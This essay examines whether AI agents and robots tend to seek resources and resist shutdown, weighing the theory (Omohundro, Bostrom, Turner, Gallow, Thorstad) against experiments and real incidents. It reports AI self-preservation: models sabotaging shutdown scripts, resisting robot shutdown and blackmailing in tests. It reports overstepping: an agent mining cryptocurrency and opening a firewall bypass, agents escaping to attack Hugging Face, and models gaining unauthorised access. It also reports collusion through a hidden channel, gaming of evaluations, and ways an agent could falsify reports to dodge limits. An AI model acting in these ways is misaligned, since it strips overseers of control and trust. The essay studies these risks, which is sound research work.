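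This text is poor evidence of anything like fear. Much of it is parody, including a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The model was also answering the same instruction repeatedly, apparently with its earlier replies still in view, which may have encouraged it to continue in the same style and go a little further each time. To recharge its battery, it kept trying to dock and called for technical support, which was much less dramatic than what it wrote.

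A cap on retries, like the one in Nav2's docking software, would have prevented most of this. Nobody had set one for the language model, so the loop continued.

Sharrock and colleagues could not recreate the breakdown in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but its reaction was far milder than the earlier model's.

### What researchers have tested since

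Language models have become much better at operating robots since Butter-Bench. In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could carry out a series of tasks with a robot dog on its own, but the model got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report that Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks people had completed in the original experiment. Opus 4.1 is also the model that sent the picture of the laptop, so its behaviour in Butter-Bench may be a poor guide to what a current model would do.

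Other tests now cover more kinds of robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of machines including a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and a real robot dog. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test with ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated humanoid. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes.

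Greater skill does not guarantee safe behaviour. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had been inside.

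The researchers designed these scenarios to expose failures, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. The results suggest that researchers need to test a model in control of a robot with a low battery, rather than only ask it what it would do. Lima and colleagues and Bajrami and colleagues ran such tests, at least in simulation, but they used older models, so their results do not show how the latest ones would behave.

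Researchers have also tested whether a language model will let people switch its robot off. Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, from February 2026, reports that a language model controlling a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulation but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes a related earlier result, which did not involve a robot, to unclear instructions, because the models complied every time once their instructions gave shutdown priority. It does not rule out some preference for self-preservation.

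Resisting shutdown and acquiring resources are different behaviors, and evidence about one does not settle whether a model will do the other. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation in language models and finds that neither tested resource acquisition. Both studies presented the model with an obvious, immediate threat, so it is hard to tell whether the model was protecting itself to achieve a goal or simply reacting to the scenario.

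The broken charger in Butter-Bench has the same weakness. A better test of resource acquisition would give a robot enough energy for its task, a way to get more, and no instruction about whether to take it. Valdemar had one shelter and the TurtleBot had one dock, so neither robot had an obvious way to take more energy than its battery could hold.

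## When resource-seeking follows from having a goal

Suppose a delivery robot has enough charge to finish its round and passes an unlocked cupboard of spare batteries, which it has no instructions about. Whether it would take one depends partly on whether its goal gives it a reason to. Theorists have tried to work out when goals give agents such reasons, mostly with far more capable agents in mind. They use words such as "want" loosely. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) allows readers to take these words to mean only that an agent acts as if it wanted something.

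Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that resources help with almost any goal. Omohundro therefore expected capable systems to seek them unless designers counteract the tendency, and Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

An agent won't necessarily seek a resource that would help it reach its goal, because the resource may not be worth the trouble of getting. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but says he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

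A robot may also have no reason to seek a useful resource if an easier option would serve its goal as well. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online encyclopedia article, warns against comparing an action only with doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. Similarly, fetching a spare battery is better than running out of power, but a robot standing next to its dock can recharge more easily.

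### What the theorems assume

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares tried to make Omohundro's argument precise in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Bensinger (2015), in *From the MIRI Blog*, describes their model, which divides a universe into regions. The agent wants certain regions to end up in certain states and can collect resources from any region to do this. Suppose a region it does not care about holds 10 units of resources, and extracting them uses up 3. The agent takes them, for a net gain of 7, unless the region's inhabitants offer a better trade. It accepts a trade worth 8, but if their best offer is worth 6, it takes the resources by force. If extraction would use up 12 units, it leaves the resources alone. Such an agent reliably leaves people alone only if the state of their region matters to its goal.

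Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model supports the strong conclusion that such agents will tend to seize all available resources, but it relies on substantial assumptions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) notes that the model has particular rules for how each region changes and for how resources used at one step produce more at the next. Under these rules, resources keep their value and can multiply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected their theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

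Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. The agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward possible. They define the power of a state s as

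power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for already being there, and the average covers a range of possible reward functions. The factor in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state with many options has high power because, whatever the rewards turn out to be, something good is probably within reach.

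Their theorems define "most" reward functions by considering every way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among states. An action tends to be optimal if it is optimal for at least as many of these rearrangements as the alternative is. Turner and colleagues proved that when two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the other, going to the larger part tends to be optimal. Being switched off is usually a state that leads only to itself, so an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time tends to do better by avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to one final screen, while other moves keep thousands of outcomes open.

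These results apply to agents that act optimally in a finite environment they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can't observe everything. Their proofs concern keeping options open, which a robot can often do with one working battery. They only conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

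### A charger and four end states

In a small example, a robot has two possible actions. One leads to a single end state, in which it is switched off for good. The other leads to a charger, where it can charge and then choose among three end states, such as a delivered parcel, a mapped building or a clean floor. If the values of all four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have zero probability and each end state is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four lie beyond the charger, so the charger route leads to the best one with probability 3/4.

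Turner and colleagues' method gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four end states, and 18 of them assign the highest value to a state beyond the charger, a probability of 3/4. With nine end states beyond the charger instead of three, the probability would be 9/10.

The advantage comes entirely from being able to choose after charging. If the charger sent the robot to one of its three end states at random, the robot would have to compare the average of three values with the fourth. Each action would then be better half the time for any symmetric distribution of values. Gallow proves more generally that when an agent with random desires faces a decision with no later choices, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two options.

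A penalty for the trip to the charger also reduces the advantage. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 0.25, the probability that the charger route is better falls from 75% to about 50%.

The example does not show that a trained robot would prefer the charger, because training does not assign values to end states at random. Engineers try to make stopping on command one of the best outcomes. If they succeed, it does not matter that most other value assignments favour the charger. If they fail, their mistakes are still unlikely to be random, so 3/4 does not estimate how often a real robot would resist being switched off.

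The example also doesn't show that the robot would seek more than one charge, because a single charge already makes all three end states reachable.

Even the first charge can be a mistake. Suppose a robot can already reach two work sites and needs to charge only to reach a third, more distant one. Charging first lets it choose among all three sites but causes a slight delay. The detour is worthwhile only when the distant site is the best, which has a probability of 1/3 if the sites' values are random. Turner and colleagues give an abstract example with the same odds to show that gaining power is not always the best way to achieve a goal.

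### Enough, as much as possible, or against orders

A robot might seek enough energy for its task, as much energy as it can get, or energy that its operator does not want it to have. People often conflate these behaviors when they argue about resource-seeking, but each requires different conditions.

An agent will seek enough energy for its task as long as the task uses energy, a supply is within reach, and a programmed threshold, evolution or reasoning connects the two. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the milk. But some spare capacity may be worthwhile. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds with probability 95% on one charge, 99% with a spare battery and 99.5% with two. If the effort of fetching each spare is as bad as losing one percentage point of success, the robot should take only one, because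 the first adds four points and the second adds half a point.

A robot has reason to seek as many resources as possible only if its goal has no finishing point. If the goal is to make as many deliveries as it can, and each charge allows 20 more, the hundredth charge is worth as much as the first. Such a goal can sound modest, as in Arbital's example of an agent that tries to keep one button pressed for as long as possible. That agent would have reason to build a fortress around the button and store energy to maintain it.

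The agent must also be able to store what it gathers. A battery fills up, but money, spare battery packs and computing capacity have much higher limits or none. The agent also needs a wide choice of actions, since a robot whose only relevant command is "dock" cannot order a solar panel, even if one would be useful.

Finally, the robot has to plan far ahead, because accumulation means using resources now to gain more later. Suppose a solar panel takes 10 units of energy to install and returns one unit every day from tomorrow on. If the robot discounts each day by a factor γ, the returns are worth γ/(1 − γ) units today. This is 9 units when γ is 0.9 and 99 units when γ is 0.99, so only the robot with the higher γ should install the panel.

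A robot can have a reason to seek energy against its operator's wishes even when its goal is limited and needs little energy. If it needs ten more minutes on a charger to finish one delivery, it has some reason to stay when the operator wants the charger for another robot. This reason can affect what the robot does only if the robot has a way around the operator, can recognise it, and would lose less by resisting than by giving way. Thornley contrasts such agents with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know that people could shut it down and could not stop them anyway, so its goals do not affect whether it shuts down. An agent can also accumulate a lot of resources without conflict if its operator has told it to buy as much electricity as a large budget allows.

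Long-range planning also makes conflict more attractive. Thornley proves that, under conditions that seem innocuous, agents patient enough to be useful will sacrifice something now to influence whether someone presses their shutdown button later. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. Some of these agents would try to prevent the press and others would try to cause it, depending on which outcome they prefer. This is a problem for engineers, who want robots patient enough to do things like charge before a long job.

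### The coffee-fetching robot

In 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an article called *Don't Fear the Terminator*. It argued that evolution gave animals a survival instinct and a drive to dominate, and that intelligent machines need have neither. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later disagreed with LeCun in an online debate about a robot with a very simple goal. Russell's slogan, which Thornley quotes from Russell's book of the same year, was "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

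In Russell's simple decision problem, a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and no reward for anything else. A person will switch it off first with probability q, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − q if it doesn't. The optimal robot therefore presses the button whenever q is above zero, even though it has no instinct for survival and no dislike of the person.

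LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can turn it off. He added that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they could add terms to the objective when they saw unexpected bad behaviour.

LeCun was right that a goal with a finishing point limits how long the conflict lasts, but people most often need to stop a robot while it is still working. His safeguards help more. If the designers subtract 0.1 for disabling a person, the robot leaves the button alone when q is 5%, but presses it when q is 20%. A penalty above 1 would prevent this at any value of q. The robot could still lock the kitchen door, though, unless the designers had thought to penalise that too. With a powerful machine, adding a penalty after the first bad incident may be too late.

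Russell's case also makes a generous assumption, that the robot can interfere with its off button. A warehouse robot's planning software cannot block its emergency stop. If the robot also cannot keep people away from the stop, its goal gives it a reason to resist being shut down, but it has no way to do so. Russell was still right on the narrow point that self-protection does not require a survival instinct. How often self-protection would appear in practice depends on which actions designers allow and which penalties they set, and Russell and LeCun disagreed about how reliably designers would choose well.

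Turner and colleagues cite LeCun and Zador among the people who suspect that fears of power-seeking come from treating machines as if they were human. Their theorems partly address this suspicion, since the power-seeking tendency they found comes from the layout of the environment.

### How far the theorems reach

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. In his analysis, such an agent is biased towards actions that leave less to chance or allow more choices later and, in many decisions, towards keeping its present desires. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or surviving.

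Gallow illustrates the difference with a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing allows more choices later, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow adds that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either.

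*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow without relying on random goals. It argues from an agent's need to persist that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage for the agent, whatever its goal. The paper concedes that the size of this disadvantage is an open question, which is a large concession because a small disadvantage would rarely outweigh the trouble of resisting. The argument also has little force for an agent whose job is nearly done, as LeCun's reply about the coffee suggests.

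David Thorstad, another philosopher, objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) to the step from wanting some power to wanting a catastrophic amount. Money would help him with many goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that the usual scenarios assume an agent with one overriding goal, which evolved agents such as humans do not have.

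A defender can reply that extra values restrain an agent only if they are the right ones and carry enough weight. A robot that values both fast deliveries and a full battery has two goals, but neither gives it a reason to share a charger.

Thorstad also criticises the way Turner and colleagues' theorems count states. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. In the charger example, suppose the switched-off state is replaced by nine harmless end states that the robot can choose among. Only three of the 12 end states now lie beyond the charger, so the charger route leads to the best one with probability 1/4 instead of 3/4. If the theorem predicts how agents behave, designers could make them harmless by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would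 regard all the harmless states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

Tarsney's way of comparing options avoids this problem. An agent that stays on can usually choose to do nothing, with roughly the same results as being off. Staying on therefore offers everything that being off does and more, however finely anyone divides the states, so an agent with random goals is more likely to stay on than not. Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation. For example, a robot sitting idle on a shared charger does not produce the same result as one a technician has switched off and carried away.

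Thorstad's last objection, about training, is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent unless it could easily have ended up with the rearranged ones. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her, and does not think he avoided the opposite values by mere luck. He expects the same to be true of a superintelligent system with imperfect but substantial moral learning. As evidence, he told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

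Bhamidipaty and colleagues' tests of Claude models in a simulated robot showed that a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act. Tarsney's version of the argument for catastrophic risk assumes that developers will find it hard to be very confident, before deployment, that training has removed a default tendency to seek power. He does not defend that assumption and is unsure how hard alignment will be, but he considers even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent system more than enough to worry about. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as a thesis that holds only under certain conditions, and accepts that critics have changed what defenders of the thesis must show by experiment.

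Tarsney proves that if one position improves on another in every direction, an agent with random goals is almost certain to prefer the better position and will accept some risk to reach it. He suggests that more money, energy or computing power could have this effect. This holds only if the extra resource helps with every goal, so it would not apply to a spare battery that a robot cannot connect.

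Most real choices involve trade-offs, and then it may be impossible to rank the options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. With the four end states, for example, an agent might be able either to rule one out, leaving the other three equally likely, or to favour one, giving it a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. An agent that likes three of the end states equally and dislikes the fourth should rule out the fourth, because it is then certain of a good result, whereas favouring one of the good ones gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that values only one end state should favour it, because this raises its chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2. No single ranking of the two options by power would predict both agents' choices.

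These trade-offs matter less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with almost any goal would want such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. Where many agents limit each other's power, the attempt is risky and they stand to gain less, so Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

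## Are well-behaved robots evidence about general agents?

Most deployed robots go to charge when they need energy and leave when they have enough. Omohundro and Bostrom worried that more general agents, which can plan far ahead and act in many ways, will tend to acquire more resources than their operators intend, whatever the agents' final goals. The robots' good behaviour could be evidence against this worry, evidence for it, or neither.

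### Needing energy without taking too much

The case against the worry starts with how often machines already seek energy. If each of Waymo's roughly 3,800 cars charges once a day, that fleet alone charges about 1.4 million times a year. Neighbours in San Francisco and Santa Monica have complained about the noise and lights, but not about cars failing to leave a charger. Even a robot that needs energy for everything it does may have use for only a limited amount.

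Greater ability hasn't obviously made robots seek more resources, either. iRobot's models with a saved map charge only as much as the remaining cleaning requires. A better planner can take less because it wastes less. On this view, an agent takes too much only if its goal is open-ended, and most owners have no reason to set such a goal.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar case for very capable AI. He argued that developers could meet a full range of demands with many separate AI services, including services that develop new services, without needing a single general agent that keeps expanding its own abilities. He observed that conventional software objectives have bounds on their purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side effects. Self-driving software, for example, drives particular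 cars, usually on particular streets, and a future system for studying cancer would run experiments in particular laboratories. His slides for a workshop that January (Drexler, 2019) listed resources and autonomy as the default goals in models of general agents, and completing the task as the default goal for AI services.

Drexler used machine translation to distinguish broad knowledge from broad goals. An ideal translator would have to understand sport, chemistry and human motives. Google had trained a single system on 12 language pairs, using no more parameters (adjustable numbers) than a system for one pair, but it only turned one piece of text into another. The training data, scoring and computing budget kept it to that job, so nobody had to write a formal definition of translation.

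This is a good argument that very capable AI can do useful work without an open-ended goal, but it is less convincing about whether owners will settle for that. Drexler himself warned of enormous risks if autonomous corporations used the same broad understanding to maximise profit without constraints. An owner who just wants more money has a use for an agent that earns as much as it can with little supervision, and a bounded service would not meet that need.

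### Almost every task creates the need

The same robots can also support the worry. Vacuuming floors, mowing lawns, carrying hospital supplies, filming from the air and sorting packages have very little in common, yet each task gives a robot a reason to seek energy, as one would expect from Omohundro and Bostrom's argument. Robots can also develop this behavior without being programmed to. Floreano and Mondada's evolved robot kept returning to its charger even though its scoring formula didn't include charging.

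The tasks themselves did not set these limits, so engineers had to add maximum charging times, fleet managers that allocate chargers, and zones that robots need permission to enter. Waymo's engineers had not planned for the surge in requests for human help during the San Francisco power cut, and its cars together requested more help than the company could supply.

Adding limits one at a time also gets harder as an agent gains options. Suppose engineers have a 99% chance of foreseeing and blocking each way an agent could take too much. If the agent has 100 ways and the engineers' oversights are independent, the chance that they block them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A capable agent that searches for a gap may well find one. Success with robots that have one or two ways to get energy is therefore weak evidence that this approach would work for an agent with a bank account and an internet connection.

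But the wide range of tasks is good evidence only for the mildest kind of resource-seeking, in which an agent gets enough energy to do its job. These machines all run on batteries, so we would expect them all to recharge. Engineers also added some of the limits for reasons unrelated to excessive resource-seeking. For example, charging stops when a battery is full because overcharging would damage it.

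### One dock, whichever view is right

A Roomba is a poor test of whether general agents tend to acquire resources. It has one battery, usually one dock, and no plug or money. It will drive to its dock, charge and leave whether or not general agents have that tendency, because it has no opportunity to take more.

This explanation fits many of the cases. The Hopkins automaton could not work out how a second battery would be useful, and a VDA 5050 warehouse robot can request a charger but cannot claim one. Robots controlled by language models are a harder case because a language model might at least come up with other ways to get power, although the TurtleBot in Butter-Bench had only one dock to drive to.

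A critic could object that weak evidence is still evidence, and that millions of robots supply a lot of it. Bayes' rule can be used to check this objection.

### What Bayes' rule makes of the record

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating the probability of a claim given new evidence. Its inputs are the probability of the claim before the evidence arrives (the prior), the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

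Suppose a robot with one dock has a 98% chance of behaving well if the worry is right and a 99% chance if it is wrong. For someone who starts out thinking the worry is 50% likely to be right, it is right in 10,000 of 20,000 equally likely cases, and the robot behaves well in 9,800 of those. The robot also behaves well in 9,900 of the 10,000 cases where the worry is wrong. The worry is therefore right in 9,800 of the 19,700 cases where the robot behaves well, so seeing good behavior lowers the person's estimate from 50% to about 49.7%.

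The formula does the same sum. Let W stand for "the worry is right" and G for "the robot behaves well", and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(W | G) = P(G | W) × P(W) / [P(G | W) × P(W) + P(G | not W) × P(not W)]

= (0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.497

The evidence changes beliefs little even with a different prior. Someone who starts at 90% ends at 89.9%, and someone who starts at 10% ends at 9.9%. The evidence is weak because the likelihood ratio, 0.98 to 0.99, is close to 1. A badly behaved robot would be stronger evidence. Its behaviour has a probability of 2% if the worry is right and 1% if it is wrong. That ratio of 2 would raise a prior of 50% to 67%.

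The number of robots seems to matter. If 100 robots each supplied separate evidence with the ratio 0.98/0.99, the ratios would multiply to about 0.36, and a prior of 50% would fall to 27%. A thousand such robots would lower it to 0.004%, so evidence from a single large warehouse could nearly refute the worry.

That multiplication is valid only if each robot is an independent test. Two Roombas of the same model run the same program. Once the first has behaved well, the second is almost certain to do so whichever view is right, so its likelihood ratio is practically 1, and a million Roombas provide little more evidence than one. Different makes of robot add a bit more, but they often behave well for the same reason: they have a charger, a battery that fills up and no other option. The strength of the evidence depends on how many different causes produced the good behavior, rather than on the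 number of robots.

### Observations that would count for more

A delivery robot that passes an unlocked cupboard of spare batteries would be a much better test, as long as it could recognise what the batteries are for and fit one. It has no instructions about them and already has enough charge for its round. Suppose such a robot leaves the batteries alone with probability 40% if the worry is right and 90% if it is wrong. If we start out 50% confident that the worry is right, seeing the robot leave the batteries would lower our confidence to 31%, and seeing it take one would raise it to 86%.

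A test of convergent resource acquisition would need several kinds of task, because the claim covers agents with very different goals. Researchers could give the same agent ten unrelated tasks and stock the cupboard with batteries that fit the agent in half the trials and batteries that don't in the other half. An agent that took both kinds equally often might just be picking things up. Convergent resource acquisition would be a more likely explanation if the agent took only usable batteries across all ten tasks.

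An agent may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. If recognising the test raised the probability of good behaviour from 40% to 80% when the worry is right, then leaving the batteries would lower the 50% prior only to 47%. Researchers have no reliable way to rule out this explanation for good behaviour. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

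Engineers could get some evidence from ordinary operations, without a staged test, by recording how often a limit actually stops a robot. Imagine two warehouse fleets in which no robot has ever occupied a charger without permission. The fleet manager has never had to turn away a robot that didn't need to charge in the first fleet, but has done so 4,000 times in the second. A list of violations would make the fleets look equally good, even though the second behaved well only because the fleet manager intervened.

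Researchers could also put successive language models in charge of the same robot, with the same goal and options, and measure the resources each one takes. If more capable models took more, that would support the worry. iRobot's more capable mapping vacuums took less, but its engineers wrote the rule that made them do so.

### Limits that an agent could plan around

A limit that restrains a robot vacuum cleaner may not restrain an agent that can look for ways around it. The limit is more likely to work on such an agent if the agent cannot alter the mechanism that enforces it and if the limit covers every form in which the agent could hold the resource.

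Capped storage meets only one of these conditions. No amount of planning will put 70 watt-hours into a 60 watt-hour battery, but the cap on each battery need not limit an agent's total resources. An agent with a gripper could charge one pack, remove it and charge another, and ten packs would hold 600 watt-hours. An agent that can sell electricity, computing time or its own labour can also convert what it cannot store into money, which has no such cap.

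A list of approved sources is weaker still if the agent can add to it. Nav2's docking software lets the program that calls it supply the position of a dock that is not on the list. This is convenient when the calling program is a fixed routine, but a general agent could use it to bypass the list. Engineers could prevent this at their own chargers by having each one check a robot's identity before supplying power, but a robot with a plug could still use an ordinary wall socket.

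A fleet manager that allocates chargers is a stronger limit because it makes the decision outside the robot. An agent could still send it false reports. Suppose a robot has a 1,000 watt-hour battery at 60% charge and reports 12% to get a charger sooner. A battery at 12% would take 880 watt-hours to fill, but this one takes only 400. A fleet manager with a meter on each charger could detect the false report after one charging session.

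Meters would help less if several agents cooperated, for example by requesting chargers on each other's behalf. Drexler thought designers could readily prevent AI systems from colluding by giving them different abilities and roles, including as each other's judges or competitors, so that a system considering a joint deception would recognise the risk. But in 2026, agents from a single developer, OpenAI, used an old wiki to communicate with each other during an evaluation despite restrictions on doing so, according to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Warehouse robots running copies of one model would be more like those agents than like the varied systems Drexler described.

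The emergency stop carries over best to general agents. Its circuit does not pass through the planning software, so a capable planner has no more control over the circuit than a simple one. An agent could still keep people away from the button, or give them no reason to press it until it is too late.

Software agents sometimes have a much weaker kind of stop, one that they can edit. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes tests by Palisade Research in which a script would shut the model down partway through a series of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it had one. Cutting the power to the computer would have stopped the model in every run, unless it was also running elsewhere.

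It is still unclear whether models can copy themselves to other computers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, covers two studies of this ability with conflicting results. Neither showed a model completing a realistic series of tasks, such as acquiring resources and evading detection, without human help.

Dependence on people for repairs restrains a robot only over months, since it can do a lot before a wheel bearing with four months left wears out. The need for repairs also gives a planning agent a reason to win people's cooperation, whether by being useful, paying them or deceiving them. Software also depends on people, who maintain the data centres it runs in. That dependence should discourage an agent from trying to do without people altogether, but it would not stop the agent from taking more than its share while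 they kept the machines running.

### What software agents have done so far

Software agents are better evidence than vacuum cleaners because many of them can write and run programs and use the internet, which gives them access to more resources. The closest match to the worry involves ROME, an AI agent that its developers trained on Alibaba's cloud servers. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that a firewall flagged attempts to reach an internal network and traffic resembling cryptocurrency mining, all coming from the training servers.

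The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. When they compared the alerts with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They report that the agent had diverted processors from training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. The prompts had not asked for any of this, and the tasks did not require it.

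If the account is right, an agent took a valuable resource without being asked, despite running in a sandbox (a computing environment meant to contain it). No warehouse robot has done anything so close to what Omohundro described. The account is weaker evidence about why the agent did it. The developers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect, but they do not explain how cryptocurrency would have helped with the tasks. The agent may have been reproducing mining code it had seen, or the training may have failed to penalise a useless habit.

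It is also unclear which model was responsible. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning but describes it in a section on preparing training data, and stronger models, including Claude, generated some of ROME's training examples. Full logs would help, as would testing whether the agent still mined when the proceeds could not be spent.

In the incidents of summer 2026, the link between the task and what the agents took is clearer. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing escaped its control in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Kapoor and Narayanan write that hundreds of agents gained internet access and broke in to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Both the access and the information would help an agent trying to score well.

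In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), some of the worry's best-known proponents, repeat another commentator's description of these events as swarms of agents coordinating to acquire resources and debating among themselves. That description is an interpretation, but even in the narrower account, agents took things they were not supposed to have for a task.

The task in such cases can be quite limited, which is a problem for Drexler's argument. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one at the UK AI Security Institute, to poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit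 of a narrow task.

Drexler could fairly reply that a bounded service also has limits on its scope, resources and side effects. In Anthropic's three incidents those limits were missing or broken, because the testers had deliberately left out the usual cyber safeguards and a misconfigured environment had given the models internet access. But the models' limited purpose did not limit the means they used, so Drexler's case depends on the other limits, which engineers have to enforce from outside the agent.

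Controlled experiments have done little to answer this question. The October 2026 review assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control, but resource acquisition was not one of them. The reviewers rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. They had favoured influential studies, so they thought their sample probably contained too many striking positive results.

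They also concluded that weak findings do not disconfirm the theory, because the behaviour might appear only in models more capable than those tested, all of which came out by mid-2025. Bayes' rule supports this conclusion when a test gave the model nothing to take, because the result is then about as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. But if a capable agent had a realistic chance to take something useful and left it alone, the theory should be considered somewhat less likely, even if a later model might behave differently.

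Limited ability also explains much of the good record of software agents so far. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although METR says that none of its conclusions changed.

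Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise begins by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe will not cause one whether or not it tends to seek power, just as a Roomba with one dock will not take a second charger. That reassurance may not last long, since the report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

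Differences between models are some of the best evidence against a tendency shared by all capable agents. In Palisade's first shutdown tests, Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions in which o3 usually did not. Chin infers from such differences that the behaviour comes from particular training choices, not from anything inherent in language models. Training can also reduce such behaviour. In one experiment, Anthropic cut Claude's blackmail rate in a made-up scenario from 65% to 19%, and newer Claude models are at or near zero on the original test.

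But Claude models were also the ones that gained unauthorised access in Anthropic's security tests, so removing one bad behaviour had not stopped them from breaking rules to complete a task. Researchers could test whether resource acquisition also varies between models by giving each one the cupboard of batteries, or a computing budget it could quietly exceed.
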